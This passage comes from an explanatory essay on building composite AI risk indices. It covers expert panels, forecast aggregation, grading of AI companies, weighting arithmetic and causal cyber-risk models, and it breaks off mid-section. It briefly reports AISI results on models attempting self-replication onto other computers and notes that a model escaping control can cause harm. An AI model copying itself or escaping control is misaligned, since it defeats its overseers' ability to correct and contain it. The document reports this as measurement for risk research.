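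Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about a fifth of the things they call 20% likely come true. These panellists are specialists in AI risk, and most have no forecasting record that anyone could check. Saeri and colleagues note that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. The 10% line is only a reference point, and small changes to the anchors could push individual risks across it and change the count of "18 of 24".

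The 24 figures don't determine the probability that AI causes some catastrophe by 2030, because that depends on how much the risks overlap. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give 85%. But if the same few disasters lie behind all 24 figures, the probability could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure. The panel did not estimate the combined probability, so anyone building an index that needs it has to ask experts for it separately.

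The choice of panel probably raised the ratings. Of 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 completed the survey; the other respondents came through a public form and professional networks. People who worry about AI may be more likely to volunteer, and each expert rated the risks in their own speciality. The study has one partial check on this, because all the experts could also choose the three risks that concerned them most, whatever their field. Weapons and power centralisation ranked near the top for both concern and severity, but overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity.

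### Other panels, other numbers

The XPT ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. It included AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about geopolitics and economics. LEAP put a very similar question to its experts in May and June 2026. Both questions were about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people, within five years. The table combines the XPT medians, which Rose Hadshar published with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the LEAP medians from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

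| Panel | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

"Slow" means that AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. LEAP's overall figure of 5% by 2100, which Globaïa's dashboard displays, lies between the figures for these two scenarios.

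The choice of panel matters most for near dates. For 2030, the XPT's experts gave a probability 35 times as high as the superforecasters', but for 2100 theirs was less than six times as high. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the experts' figure by 34.

The size of the harm matters at least as much. LEAP also asked how likely AI is to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, superforecasters 70% and the general public 35%. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median expert said only 1% to 5%. So superforecasters don't always give lower estimates than experts. They seem to doubt that AI will kill hundreds of millions of people, but think a serious accident or attack is quite likely.

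These results make the Delphi study's 21.5% look high. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance of the smaller event by 2031, or nearer 15% if that figure assumes the event happens by 2050. The Delphi panel gave a similar probability to a catastrophe from one of its 24 risks by 2030, although its death threshold was 20,000 times higher. The financial thresholds are the same, though, and perhaps most experts in both studies were thinking about money. The Delphi figure also covers political harms, which LEAP's event leaves out, and it is a mean, whereas LEAP used medians. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and when experts disagree that much, a few very worried ones can pull the mean well above the median. The Delphi data are public, so readers can calculate the medians before comparing the two panels.

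### Which panel to believe

In the little evidence available from the XPT's resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but experts did better on AI. Experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while superforecasters had assigned 9.7%. For gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025, experts had assigned 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

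Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. LEAP's results suggest that underestimating progress can lead to underestimating the danger, since its experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid. A panel that expected slow progress in 2022 may therefore have given risk figures that were too low even by its own reasoning. This seems a good reason not to use the superforecasters' 2022 figures in an index today. It's a weaker reason to trust the experts' 12%, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation across the tournament between accuracy on the short-run questions and views on long-run risk.

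More discussion may not lead the groups to agree. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of debate, in which participants had incentives to share their best arguments, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. An index builder shouldn't expect three rounds of anonymous comments to do better. If a panel does converge quickly, it's worth checking the written reasons to see whether people found an argument convincing or just moved towards the average.

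The tournament also tried to reward good judgement about events too distant to check. It used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predicted the other participants' forecasts and scored higher the closer they came. The top fifth of AI experts by this score put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the figure for all the AI experts. But that group had only five people, and skill at guessing colleagues' opinions may have little to do with skill at predicting catastrophes. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that the numbers could be too high or too low.

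For an index, keeping the same panel of experts may matter more than finding the best one. If the same people answer the same question every six months, their shared bias probably won't change much, so a rise in the index is more likely to reflect new evidence. Replacing half the panel can make the index jump even if no expert has changed their mind.

### How the Future of Life Institute's reviewers grade

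Reviewers can also grade what companies have already done, as they do for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, organised it under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent it to seven reviewers. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Reviewers gave each company one letter grade for a whole domain, such as governance or current harms, rather than a grade for each indicator, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count.

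Not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute averaged the available grades to get a domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. It quotes some of the reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential and doesn't publish the spread.

A panel that agrees and a panel that is sharply divided can produce the same average grade. If seven reviewers all give a company a C, the average is 2.0. If three give it an A, one a C and three an F, the average is also 2.0. In the first case, the reviewers agree that the company is mediocre. In the second, they either read the evidence differently or disagree about what matters, and a minister would want to find out which before acting on the grade.

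Without the spread of reviewers' grades, readers also can't tell whether a change in a grade is meaningful. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter edition to a C, with a score of 2.28. A C+ starts at 2.3, and the report still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+ in one place. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, its overall score would have risen by 0.03 and it would have kept its C+. The panel had also gained a member and the index had added two indicators, so the score could have changed even if OpenAI's conduct hadn't.

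Comparisons between domains have a similar weakness. The institute assigned reviewers to domains by expertise, and specialists in extinction risk might grade more harshly than specialists in whistleblowing law. This could partly explain why the institute found existential safety to be the weakest domain across the industry, though the finding may well be true and the reviewers' comments support it. Comparisons between companies within a domain are more reliable, provided the same reviewers graded all nine companies, because a harsh reviewer then lowers every score.

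Reviewers may be franker about a company if their grades are confidential, especially if it funds their field or hires their students. But the institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone. The Delphi researchers do something similar in MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, which lets readers open the full distribution of ratings for each risk.

### Discretion or a fixed scoring guide

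The institute gives its reviewers grading scales based on absolute standards, but leaves them a lot of freedom within those scales. It concedes that this freedom is in tension with consistency across reviewers and domains.

Letting reviewers use discretion helps when a company's written policy is better than its practice. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on quality, but reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Under a scoring guide that gave points for a policy's contents, Meta would have earned credit for the document. Reviewers can also respond to problems that the guide's writers did not foresee, and companies find it harder to earn easy points from reviewers than from a checklist.

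If reviewers choose their own weights, they can appear to disagree about a company when they agree. Suppose two reviewers would both give a company an A for its written policies and an F for its record. One counts the policies for three quarters of the overall grade and gives the company a B. The other counts the record for three quarters and gives it a D. The company can't tell from the average of these grades what it should fix.

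A fixed guide also settles how to grade a company when evidence is missing. In the governance domain, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. A company that discloses nothing could get an F from the first group and a higher grade from the second. With a written rule, reviewers would at least treat every company the same way, whether the rule is to count missing disclosure as failure or to leave the indicator out.

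An index can combine the two approaches. Reviewers could score each indicator against a guide, then raise or lower the domain grade if they give a written reason, and the index could publish both versions of the grade. This would take reviewers more time, because scoring 37 indicators for nine companies requires 333 judgements, while a reviewer who covers everything now gives 54 domain grades. Having staff apply the guide and asking reviewers only for the adjustments would reduce this time.

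## Scaling, weighting and combining the components

Test scores, expert probabilities and letter grades come in different units. Anyone who wants a single number has to put them on a common scale, decide how much weight to give each and choose a formula to combine them. These choices can change which company or model looks most dangerous, even when nobody disputes the evidence.

The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers country rankings, but the same arithmetic applies to AI models and companies. The handbook describes building an index as mostly a craft, with few universally accepted rules, and says an index should be judged by whether it suits its purpose.

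### Putting the components on one scale

The most common method is *min-max scaling*:

x′ = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the raw value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values of that indicator. The lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 100. The main alternative is the *standard score*:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around the mean. A model with a standard score of 1 is one standard deviation above the mean. If a high value means safety on one indicator and danger on another, the designer also has to reverse one of them before combining them.

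With either method, a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose three models can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert 10, 20 and 60 minutes respectively, and then a fourth model is released that can complete 240-minute tasks.

| Task length | Min-max, three models | Min-max, four models | Standard score, three models | Standard score, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
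| 10 minutes | 0 | 0 | −0.93 | −0.78 |
| 20 minutes | 20 | 4 | −0.46 | −0.67 |
| 60 minutes | 100 | 22 | 1.39 | −0.24 |
| 240 minutes | – | 100 | – | 1.70 |

The 60-minute model falls from 100 to 22 although its abilities haven't changed. Such relative scores are fine for ranking the models of one month, but they can't show whether danger is rising, because the best model always scores 100 and the average standard score is always zero.

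A designer who wants to track change can fix the minimum and maximum in advance, for example at zero and 2,400 minutes (a 40-hour working week). The 60-minute model then scores 2.5 and the 240-minute model scores 10, regardless of which other models are released. The designer also has to let scores go above 100, or the index will stop rising once models pass 40 hours.

The length of tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling, so a designer might take logarithms first, which makes every doubling worth the same number of points. The OECD handbook's running example, a United Nations index of countries' technology, does this for telephones and electricity because they matter most at early stages of development. In an AI index, going from 10 minutes to 20 would then count as adding as much danger as going from 20 hours to 40. That could be badly wrong if serious attacks only become possible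 at around 40 hours, and no statistical method can settle whether each doubling adds the same danger.

### When a strength should offset a weakness

Most indices combine their components with a *weighted arithmetic mean*:

A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The main alternative is the *weighted geometric mean*:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

In both formulas the weights add up to 1. If two components score 90 and 10 and have equal weights, their arithmetic mean is 50 and their geometric mean is 30 (the square root of 900).

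With the arithmetic mean, a gain on one component makes up for a loss on another at a fixed rate. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.3, one point on the first is worth two points on the second. With the geometric mean, a point is worth more on a weak component than on a strong one. If two equally weighted components score 10 and 90, raising the 10 to 20 lifts the geometric mean from 30 to 42, but raising the 90 to 100 lifts it only to 32, while either change adds 5 to the arithmetic mean. So a company that wants a better score has a reason to fix its worst area under the geometric mean, and to fix whatever is cheapest under the arithmetic mean.

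The geometric mean gives extra weight to a serious problem only if high scores mean safety. If a model scores 90 for biological danger and 10 for cyber danger, the geometric mean is 30, which understates the biological danger even more than the arithmetic mean of 50 does. If the model is scored for safety instead, its scores are 10 and 90. The geometric mean is still 30, but that now corresponds to a danger of 70. A zero on any component makes the geometric mean zero, so a designer who uses it should be sure that a zero on one component justifies a zero overall.

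A better way to choose a formula is to work out how the components combine in practice. Suppose the 90 and the 10 are the percentages of attacks that two safeguards stop. If every attack has to get past both, and they fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of attacks succeed. The combined protection is 91%, so the strong safeguard almost completely makes up for the weak one. If attackers can choose which safeguard to face, they will choose the weak one, and the protection is 10%. If half of the attackers happen to face each safeguard, it's 50%. None of these cases gives 30, the geometric mean. The geometric mean penalizes uneven results, which may be reasonable, but it doesn't model the attacks here.

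The same reasoning helps with whole categories of harm. Expected deaths from different causes add up, so a fall in expected deaths from cyberattacks offsets an equal rise from biological attacks. But a good system for labelling AI-generated images does nothing to stop someone from stealing a model. The builders of an index therefore need a reason to let a high score for labelling make up for a low score for model security.

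### Nominal and effective weights

The *nominal weight* is the one the designer assigns, and the *effective weight* is the share of the movement in the index that the component actually produces. They can differ enormously. For components that are uncorrelated (knowing one tells you nothing about the other), component i's share of the variance in the index is:

wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ²)

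A component's influence on an index depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. If two uncorrelated components have equal weights and standard deviations of 20 and 5, the first contributes 0.5² × 20² = 100 to the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the index, and the second contributes 0.5² × 5² = 6.25. The first therefore produces 100/106.25, or about 94%, of the variance, so the index almost entirely measures that component despite the equal weights. To give both components equal influence, the designer can convert them to standard scores and keep the equal weights, or weight the first at 0.2 and the second at 0.8.

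An index that averages raw test scores, as the Center for AI Safety's does, gives the most influence to the tests that spread the models' scores out most. Min-max scaling doesn't solve this, because two components can both run from 0 to 100 while one has most of its values bunched together.

Standard scores don't fully solve the problem either, because components are usually correlated. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who scores her staff on publications, teaching and administration, converts all three to standard scores and weights them equally. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the final score is 0.66 for teaching and only 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much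 as publications. In the same way, an AI index that gave equal weight to one biology test and two similar hacking tests would mostly measure hacking. Its designer could average the two hacking tests first and then combine the result with the biology score.

Published rankings have this problem too. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education* university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% and recruiters' opinions had 10%. Paruolo and colleagues calculated that the variance of the final scores would fall, on average, by about 20% if the teacher ratio were the same for every university, and by about 50% if recruiters' opinions were the same. They also found that developers often could not achieve the announced importance of each component with any set of non-negative weights, because the components were correlated.

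A low effective weight is sometimes harmless. If every company fails at preparing for extinction risks, that component can't separate one company from another, but it should still lower all their scores. Effective weights matter more when people use an index to rank companies or track changes than when they use it to judge every company against a fixed standard.

### Reweighting the Future of Life Institute's grades

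The Future of Life Institute weights its six domains equally. Readers can test how much the ranking depends on those weights by converting the published letter grades into grade points. The table does this for three companies in the Summer 2026 edition.

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F (0) | F (0) | D- (0.7) |
| Current Harms | C- (1.7) | C- (1.7) | F (0) |
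| Safety Frameworks | D- (0.7) | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) |
| Existential Safety | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) |
| Governance and Accountability | F (0) | D- (0.7) | F (0) |
| Information Sharing | D (1.0) | D (1.0) | D (1.0) |
| **Average of letters, equal weights** | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| **Average of letters, Current Harms at half weight** | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| **Published score** | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

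With equal weights, Z.ai is ahead of xAI. Someone who cares mostly about future catastrophes might give Current Harms half the weight of the other domains, which puts xAI ahead. There are other reasons to give that domain less weight: it relies heavily on benchmark results, and the institute says it probably understates the extent of the harm.

The exercise is only illustrative, because the letters are rounded. The institute appears to round down, as it did with OpenAI's overall score, so an F can stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7. This explains why all three letter averages are lower than the published scores, and why Alibaba Cloud ranks above Z.ai on the letter averages even though Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher.

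The published scores show that xAI's lead comes from the rounding. Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 means that its six unrounded domain scores add up to about 5.3, and xAI's 0.65 means that its scores add up to 3.9, so Z.ai leads by about 1.4 points. Halving the weight of Current Harms removes half of Z.ai's lead in that domain. Z.ai's C- there means a score below 2.0, and xAI can't have scored below 0, so the change removes less than one point and Z.ai stays ahead. xAI could overtake it only if Current Harms had less than about a third of the weight of each other domain. The institute could make this calculation unnecessary by publishing the domain scores to two decimal places.

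The letter grades also give a rough idea of the effective weights. Companies' grades range from D- to B+ for Information Sharing, but only from F to D+ for Existential Safety. The variance is almost three times as large for Information Sharing, so differences in openness probably affect the ranking more than differences in preparation for extinction risks, although the two domains have the same nominal weight.

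### Testing many weightings

Trying one alternative set of weights is better than trying none, but readers may suspect that the designer chose it for the result. A fairer test is to draw random weights that add up to 1, recalculate every company's score, record how the companies rank, and repeat this perhaps 10,000 times.

To make every possible weighting equally likely, the designer can take six random numbers between 0 and 1, replace each with minus its natural logarithm and divide the results by their total. (Simply dividing six random numbers by their total produces too many weightings that are close to equal.) For the institute's letters, the simulation isn't necessary, because one can calculate the exact shares:

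| Comparison | Weightings in which the first company scores higher |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 100% |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 100% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | 100% |
| Meta and Z.ai | 93% |
| Meta and Alibaba Cloud | 90% |
| xAI and DeepSeek | 86% |
| Alibaba Cloud and xAI | 78% |
| Z.ai and xAI | 60% |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the first three places under every weighting, because each has at least as good a letter grade in every domain as the companies below it. Anyone who accepts the grades therefore has to accept that order, even if they reject the weights. The order of Z.ai and xAI, however, is little better than chance.

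These shares depend on which weightings the test allows. Many of the random weightings put most of the weight on a single domain, which few people would defend. If each domain's weight varies only between 0.5 and 1.5 times its equal share, before rescaling the weights to sum to 1, Z.ai beats xAI in 89% of cases instead of 60%. A designer who reports that a ranking is robust therefore has to say how much the weights were allowed to vary.

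A ranking that holds under 100% of the weightings tested can also be wrong. When scores are calculated from the letter grades, Alibaba Cloud ranks above Z.ai under every weighting that gives Governance and Accountability any weight, but Z.ai is ahead in the published scores. The test varied the weights but not the rounding in the letter grades. The OECD recommends also varying the choice of indicators, the scaling, the method for filling in missing data and the type of average. For an index based on expert grades, leaving out one reviewer at a time would also help.

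The choice of evidence can affect a ranking more than any choice of weights. In 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI, which rates companies' written safety policies, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Google DeepMind has a better grade than Meta in all six domains of the Future of Life Institute's index, so no reweighting of those domains could put Meta ahead. The two assessments are from different dates, but SaferAI's researchers found a similar disagreement with an earlier edition of the index and attributed it to their narrower focus on written commitments.

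A short published table like the one above is probably enough for most readers. The designer should add the range of weights, the highest and lowest rank each company reached, and the smallest change in weights that reverses the order of each close pair. With the letter grades, for example, xAI overtakes Z.ai when the weight of Current Harms falls below 59% of the weight of each other domain. If the unrounded component scores are also available, readers who dislike the designer's weights can use their own.

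### A fixed tree of criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains how SaferAI calculates its ratings. SaferAI fixes every weight in advance, whereas the Future of Life Institute's reviewers choose their own emphasis within a domain. SaferAI's 65 criteria form a tree with four main branches, each weighted 25%: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. These divide into smaller branches with their own weights. The researchers score each criterion from 0% to 100%, then combine the scores up the tree using these weights.

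Anthropic's score for risk identification comes out like this:

| Part of the branch | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying known risks | 40% | 37.5% | 15.0 |
| Identifying unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Modelling how risks lead to harm | 40% | 28.5% | 11.4 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **26.4** |

Each of these parts is also an average. Anthropic got 50% for covering the main risks in the literature and 25% for justifying what it left out, which average to 37.5% with equal weights. The 28.5% combines 25% for having and publishing risk models (weighted 40%), 21.25% for the method behind them (weighted 40%) and 50% for having outsiders check them (weighted 20%). The branch total of about 26% contributes 6.6 points to Anthropic's overall 34%.

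A company can use the tree to calculate how many points an improvement would add to its score. Looking for unknown risks makes up a fifth of a branch that counts for a quarter of the total, so a perfect process for it would add 5 points to Anthropic's score. However, Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good the process behind it is.

A component's influence on differences in overall scores depends on how much its own scores vary, as well as on its weight. Classifying known risks has twice the weight of identifying unknown ones, but the twelve companies' scores range from 10% to 63% for known risks and only from 0% to 10% for unknown ones. After weighting, the variance from known risks is about 70 times as large. Identifying unknown risks therefore contributes almost nothing to the differences between companies' overall scores, although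 it lowers all of them, which is fair if the companies are all neglecting it.

In a few places the tree uses the higher of two scores instead of their average. For safeguards on released models, a company gets credit either for defining its measures and proving that they work, or for having a strong outside party verify them. Anthropic averaged 40% on the first and scored 10% on the second, so it received 40%. One strength can therefore fully replace another that serves the same purpose, but it can't make up for failures elsewhere.

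### A penalty for serious violations

Some failures seem too serious to just average with other scores. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) grades 135 countries and jurisdictions on how they govern AI, and multiplies the final score by a penalty for such failures.

The index averages five dimensions with equal weights, among them labour, safety and the use of AI in public services. Within each dimension, government policy counts for 60%, background conditions such as the rule of law for 30% and the work of civil society groups for 10%. A high score on one component can therefore make up for much of a low score on another. Tunisia scored 0 for policy but 49 for background conditions, and its overall score was 16.4. Somalia scored 9.6 for policy but only 21 for background conditions, and its overall score was lower, at 12.1.

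The penalty depends on how many categories of unacceptable AI use researchers documented in a country, such as mass biometric surveillance, social scoring or AI weapons. The country's score is multiplied by 0.96 for one category, 0.93 for two, 0.91 for three and 0.90 for four or more. The Netherlands averaged 77.2 across the five dimensions, the highest of any country. The maximum penalty cut its score to 69.5 and moved the country to fifth place, behind Norway, Italy, Ireland and France.

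The penalty can therefore change the ranking at the top, but it's a weak protection against offsetting. A government can never lose more than a tenth of its score, however badly it behaves. The first category lowers the score by 4% and the fourth by only 1%, so a government that already has three loses little by adding another. The penalty also depends on the number of categories and not their severity, so a discriminatory benefits system lowers the score as much as using AI weapons in a war. Because the penalty is a percentage, governments with lower scores lose fewer points. The Netherlands loses 7.7 points for four categories, while Myanmar loses only half a point for one and would lose little more than a point for four.

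Adams and colleagues concede that a country that commits serious violations may still score relatively well. They also warn that open countries may look worse because journalists and campaigners there can find and report violations. A larger penalty would deal with the first problem but worsen the second.

The designer of an AI risk index could use a cap instead. For example, no company could score above a D overall if it released a model that gave substantial help with biological weapons, however good its whistleblowing policy. A cap is blunt, and people will argue about where to set it, but good results elsewhere can't outweigh it, as they can a 10% penalty. It should apply only to failures that the designer can detect about equally well in every company. Otherwise it will penalize companies for being more open.

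### The case for not combining

The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between people who combine indicators into a composite and people who would stop at a good set of indicators. The second group's main objection is that the weights are arbitrary. The handbook also warns that a composite can hide serious failings in one area and make it harder to see what needs fixing. It adds that official statisticians may resent having their work disappear behind "a single number of dubious significance".

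AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives trends separately for each domain instead of combining them. It describes progress over time and does not compare particular models or developers. Between 2023 and 2025, success on its tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60%. The share of apprentice-level cyber tasks that models completed rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. Public models trailed proprietary ones by only four to eight months, and over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The best safeguards had become much harder to break.

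An average of these components would be hard to interpret. Better safeguards against misuse do not make up for a greater ability to self-replicate, because a model that escapes control can do harm without anyone jailbreaking it. An official who regulates DNA suppliers also needs the biology results, while one who protects hospitals from hackers needs the cyber results. Neither could work out what to do from a rise in the overall index from 61 to 67.

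One argument for a composite is that readers combine the trends anyway. A minister who wants to know whether things are getting worse will give some trends more weight than others, perhaps because one was on the first page or in the newspaper. Two ministers could draw opposite conclusions from the same report because one is thinking mainly of self-replication and the other of safeguards, and not notice that their weights differ. Even a report without a composite gives some trends more weight, because its editors decide what goes first. AISI's report opens with a chart of cyber, autonomy, and chemistry and biology, and covers the improvement in safeguards later. A published formula at least gives people specific weights to criticise and test.

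This reply correctly describes what readers do, but it doesn't show that the designer's weights are better than theirs. The official who regulates DNA suppliers is right to give biology nearly all the weight, and an official index with equal weights would be less useful to them than their own judgement. Combining the components seems most useful when many people face the same choice, such as which of nine companies to buy from, and the ranking stays much the same under most reasonable weightings. When it doesn't, publishing the components and leaving the close pairs unranked loses very little.

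Weights are least arbitrary when the components share a unit that people care about. Nobody can say how many points on a hacking test equal one grade in governance. But if each component measures expected deaths over the same period, and no death is counted twice, the components can simply be added.

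## Building the number from forecasts or a causal model

Later events can't prove a company's C+ grade wrong, because the grade doesn't correspond to anything in the world. A builder who wants a number that can be checked against events has two main options. One is to combine forecasts on questions that will have a definite answer by a set date, as Metaculus does. The other is to model the steps that lead to a harm and estimate each one, as SaferAI has done for cyberattacks. Combining forecasts gives a score without a unit, while a causal model can give an amount of damage per year. Both methods include parts that are hard or impossible to check and that can greatly change the result.

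### A weighted average of forecasts

In a Metaculus index, each weight also has a sign, because the author decides whether a yes should raise or lower the reading. If pᵢ is the forecast probability of a yes and wᵢ is the weight (negative when a yes is bad news), a formula that gives a weighted average between −100 and 100 is:

I = 100 × [w₁(2p₁ − 1) + … + wₙ(2pₙ − 1)] / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

The term 2p − 1 turns a probability p into a number from −1 (certain no) to 1 (certain yes). The three questions below are invented.

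| Question | Weight w | Probability of yes p | 2p − 1 | w × (2p − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a law require outside audits? | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Will a major government close its AI testing institute? | −2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Will a public list of AI incidents exist? | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.4 and the weights, ignoring their signs, add up to 6, so the index is 100 × 1.4/6, or about 23. More than half of that comes from the second question, where forecasters think a bad outcome probably won't happen. If the probability of the audit law rises from 60% to 70%, the index rises by 10 points. Readers can trace every change in the index to a question, which they can't do with IMD's clock.

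Metaculus describes the reading as, in some sense, a forecast of the index's final value once all the questions have resolved. With this formula, that holds even if the questions are related to one another. But the reading doesn't show how uncertain the final value is. An index of 0 might mean that every question stands at 50%, so the index could still finish almost anywhere, or that half the weight is on guaranteed successes and half on guaranteed failures, so it will finish at 0.

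### How a workshop chose the readiness questions

The questions in the AGI Readiness Index came from a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024. Metaculus asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and to name three questions they would ask an oracle about the world right before then. Participants criticised and defended each other's questions, then each distributed ten points among them, which narrowed the list to eight. Two questions tied for the highest preliminary weight, one about laws requiring companies to follow their own safety policies, undergo outside audits and be transparent, and the other about a public list of safety incidents. Metaculus also planned a question on whether a global treaty would set up ways to share the benefits of AI before January 2, 2030.

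This procedure is better for choosing questions to ask an oracle than for building an index. Participants had a reason to avoid questions they thought they could already answer, since asking those would be a waste. If everyone at the workshop had been sure that nobody would know how to control AGI by 2030, they might have left out the question of whether anyone would, although it matters far more to readiness than an incident list does. The index can therefore reflect news about uncertain matters, but a value of 20 doesn't mean society is slightly more ready than unready.

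A smaller problem is that the questions aren't conditional on AGI being close. The treaty question, for example, is whether a treaty will exist by 2030, regardless of whether AGI is about to arrive. Governments would probably do more if they could see AGI coming, so forecasts on such questions may understate preparations in the one case the index is about.

Resolved questions test the forecasts but not the weights. Suppose that in the invented example the audit law passes, no major government closes its institute, and nobody sets up an incident list. The index finishes at 67 with weights of 3, −2 and 1, but at 0 with weights of 1, −2 and 3. The forecasters' scores on the three questions are the same in both cases, so they can't show which weights better reflect readiness.

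Metaculus says that authors may base weights on a quantitative measure or on little more than intuition. One such measure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's work on conditional trees, which looks for the questions most informative about some ultimate question. If forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 4% with an audit law and 6% without one, but at 4.9% with an incident list and 5.1% without one, the law would deserve ten times the list's weight. This method requires a definition of the catastrophe, which an index doesn't otherwise require. The weight can also have an unexpected sign. Parliaments often legislate after a scare, so forecasters might reasonably think catastrophe more likely if the law passes, even if the law itself helps.

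### Foretell and departures from trend

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, tried a more elaborate version in 2020 with a project called Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) starts with three scenarios for 2025. In one, US-China tension has risen while the AI industry has declined and come to rely on defence money. The paper breaks each scenario into predictors, such as rising tension, and chooses metrics for each predictor, such as trade between the two countries. Foretell had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students, who predicted the metrics.

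A metric's score is its expected departure from trend:

departure = (crowd forecast − projection from past data) / width of the projection's 95% interval

For 2021, the crowd expected US-China trade of $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9 in the direction of more tension. Among the other three metrics of tension, visas for Chinese nationals scored 1.1, American opinion of China scored 0.5, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace scored 0. The average of all four was 0.6. With half the weight on trade and a tenth on the incursions, the average would have been 0.8.

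Page and colleagues did not combine the predictors into a score for each scenario. They judged that, with so few metrics, a second round of weighting would magnify errors without adding insight. Builders of AI risk indices could often skip this step too. The trend measure needs more care, because it tracks departures from the projection rather than the level of danger. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every eight months, as projected, the measure will be zero every year even though the danger is growing.

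CSET later checked the first 16 metrics to resolve. The crowd's average error was 0.34 interval widths, against about 0.55 for the projections. The crowd did better on eight metrics and the projections on three, with five ties. This is a small sample, and some questions stayed open during the period they asked about, so forecasters may have seen part of the answer. (Where CSET checked earlier forecasts, it found no material difference.)

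The crowd expected the Pentagon's spending on AI contracts and grants to be well above trend, but it was below trend, one of the crowd's worst misses. In *Future Indices*, rising defence spending on AI had been one of the two predictors favouring the scenarios that Page and colleagues considered most likely. So a crowd can beat the projections on average and still be wrong about a measure that the overall picture depends on.

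Cultivate Labs, which built Foretell's platform, has a method similar to Foretell's for breaking big questions into drivers and then into forecasting questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative uses the Cultivate Labs method, and Metaculus says the method heavily influenced its own indices.

### From a hacking test to dollars per year

A causal model starts from the harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

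Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The researchers cut about 560 possible combinations to nine, mainly by dropping those that were unrealistic, historically rare or unlikely to benefit from AI. In the scenario they studied most closely, a gang of about ten experienced criminals breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. The gang copies the company's data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

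The next step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no meaningful help from AI:

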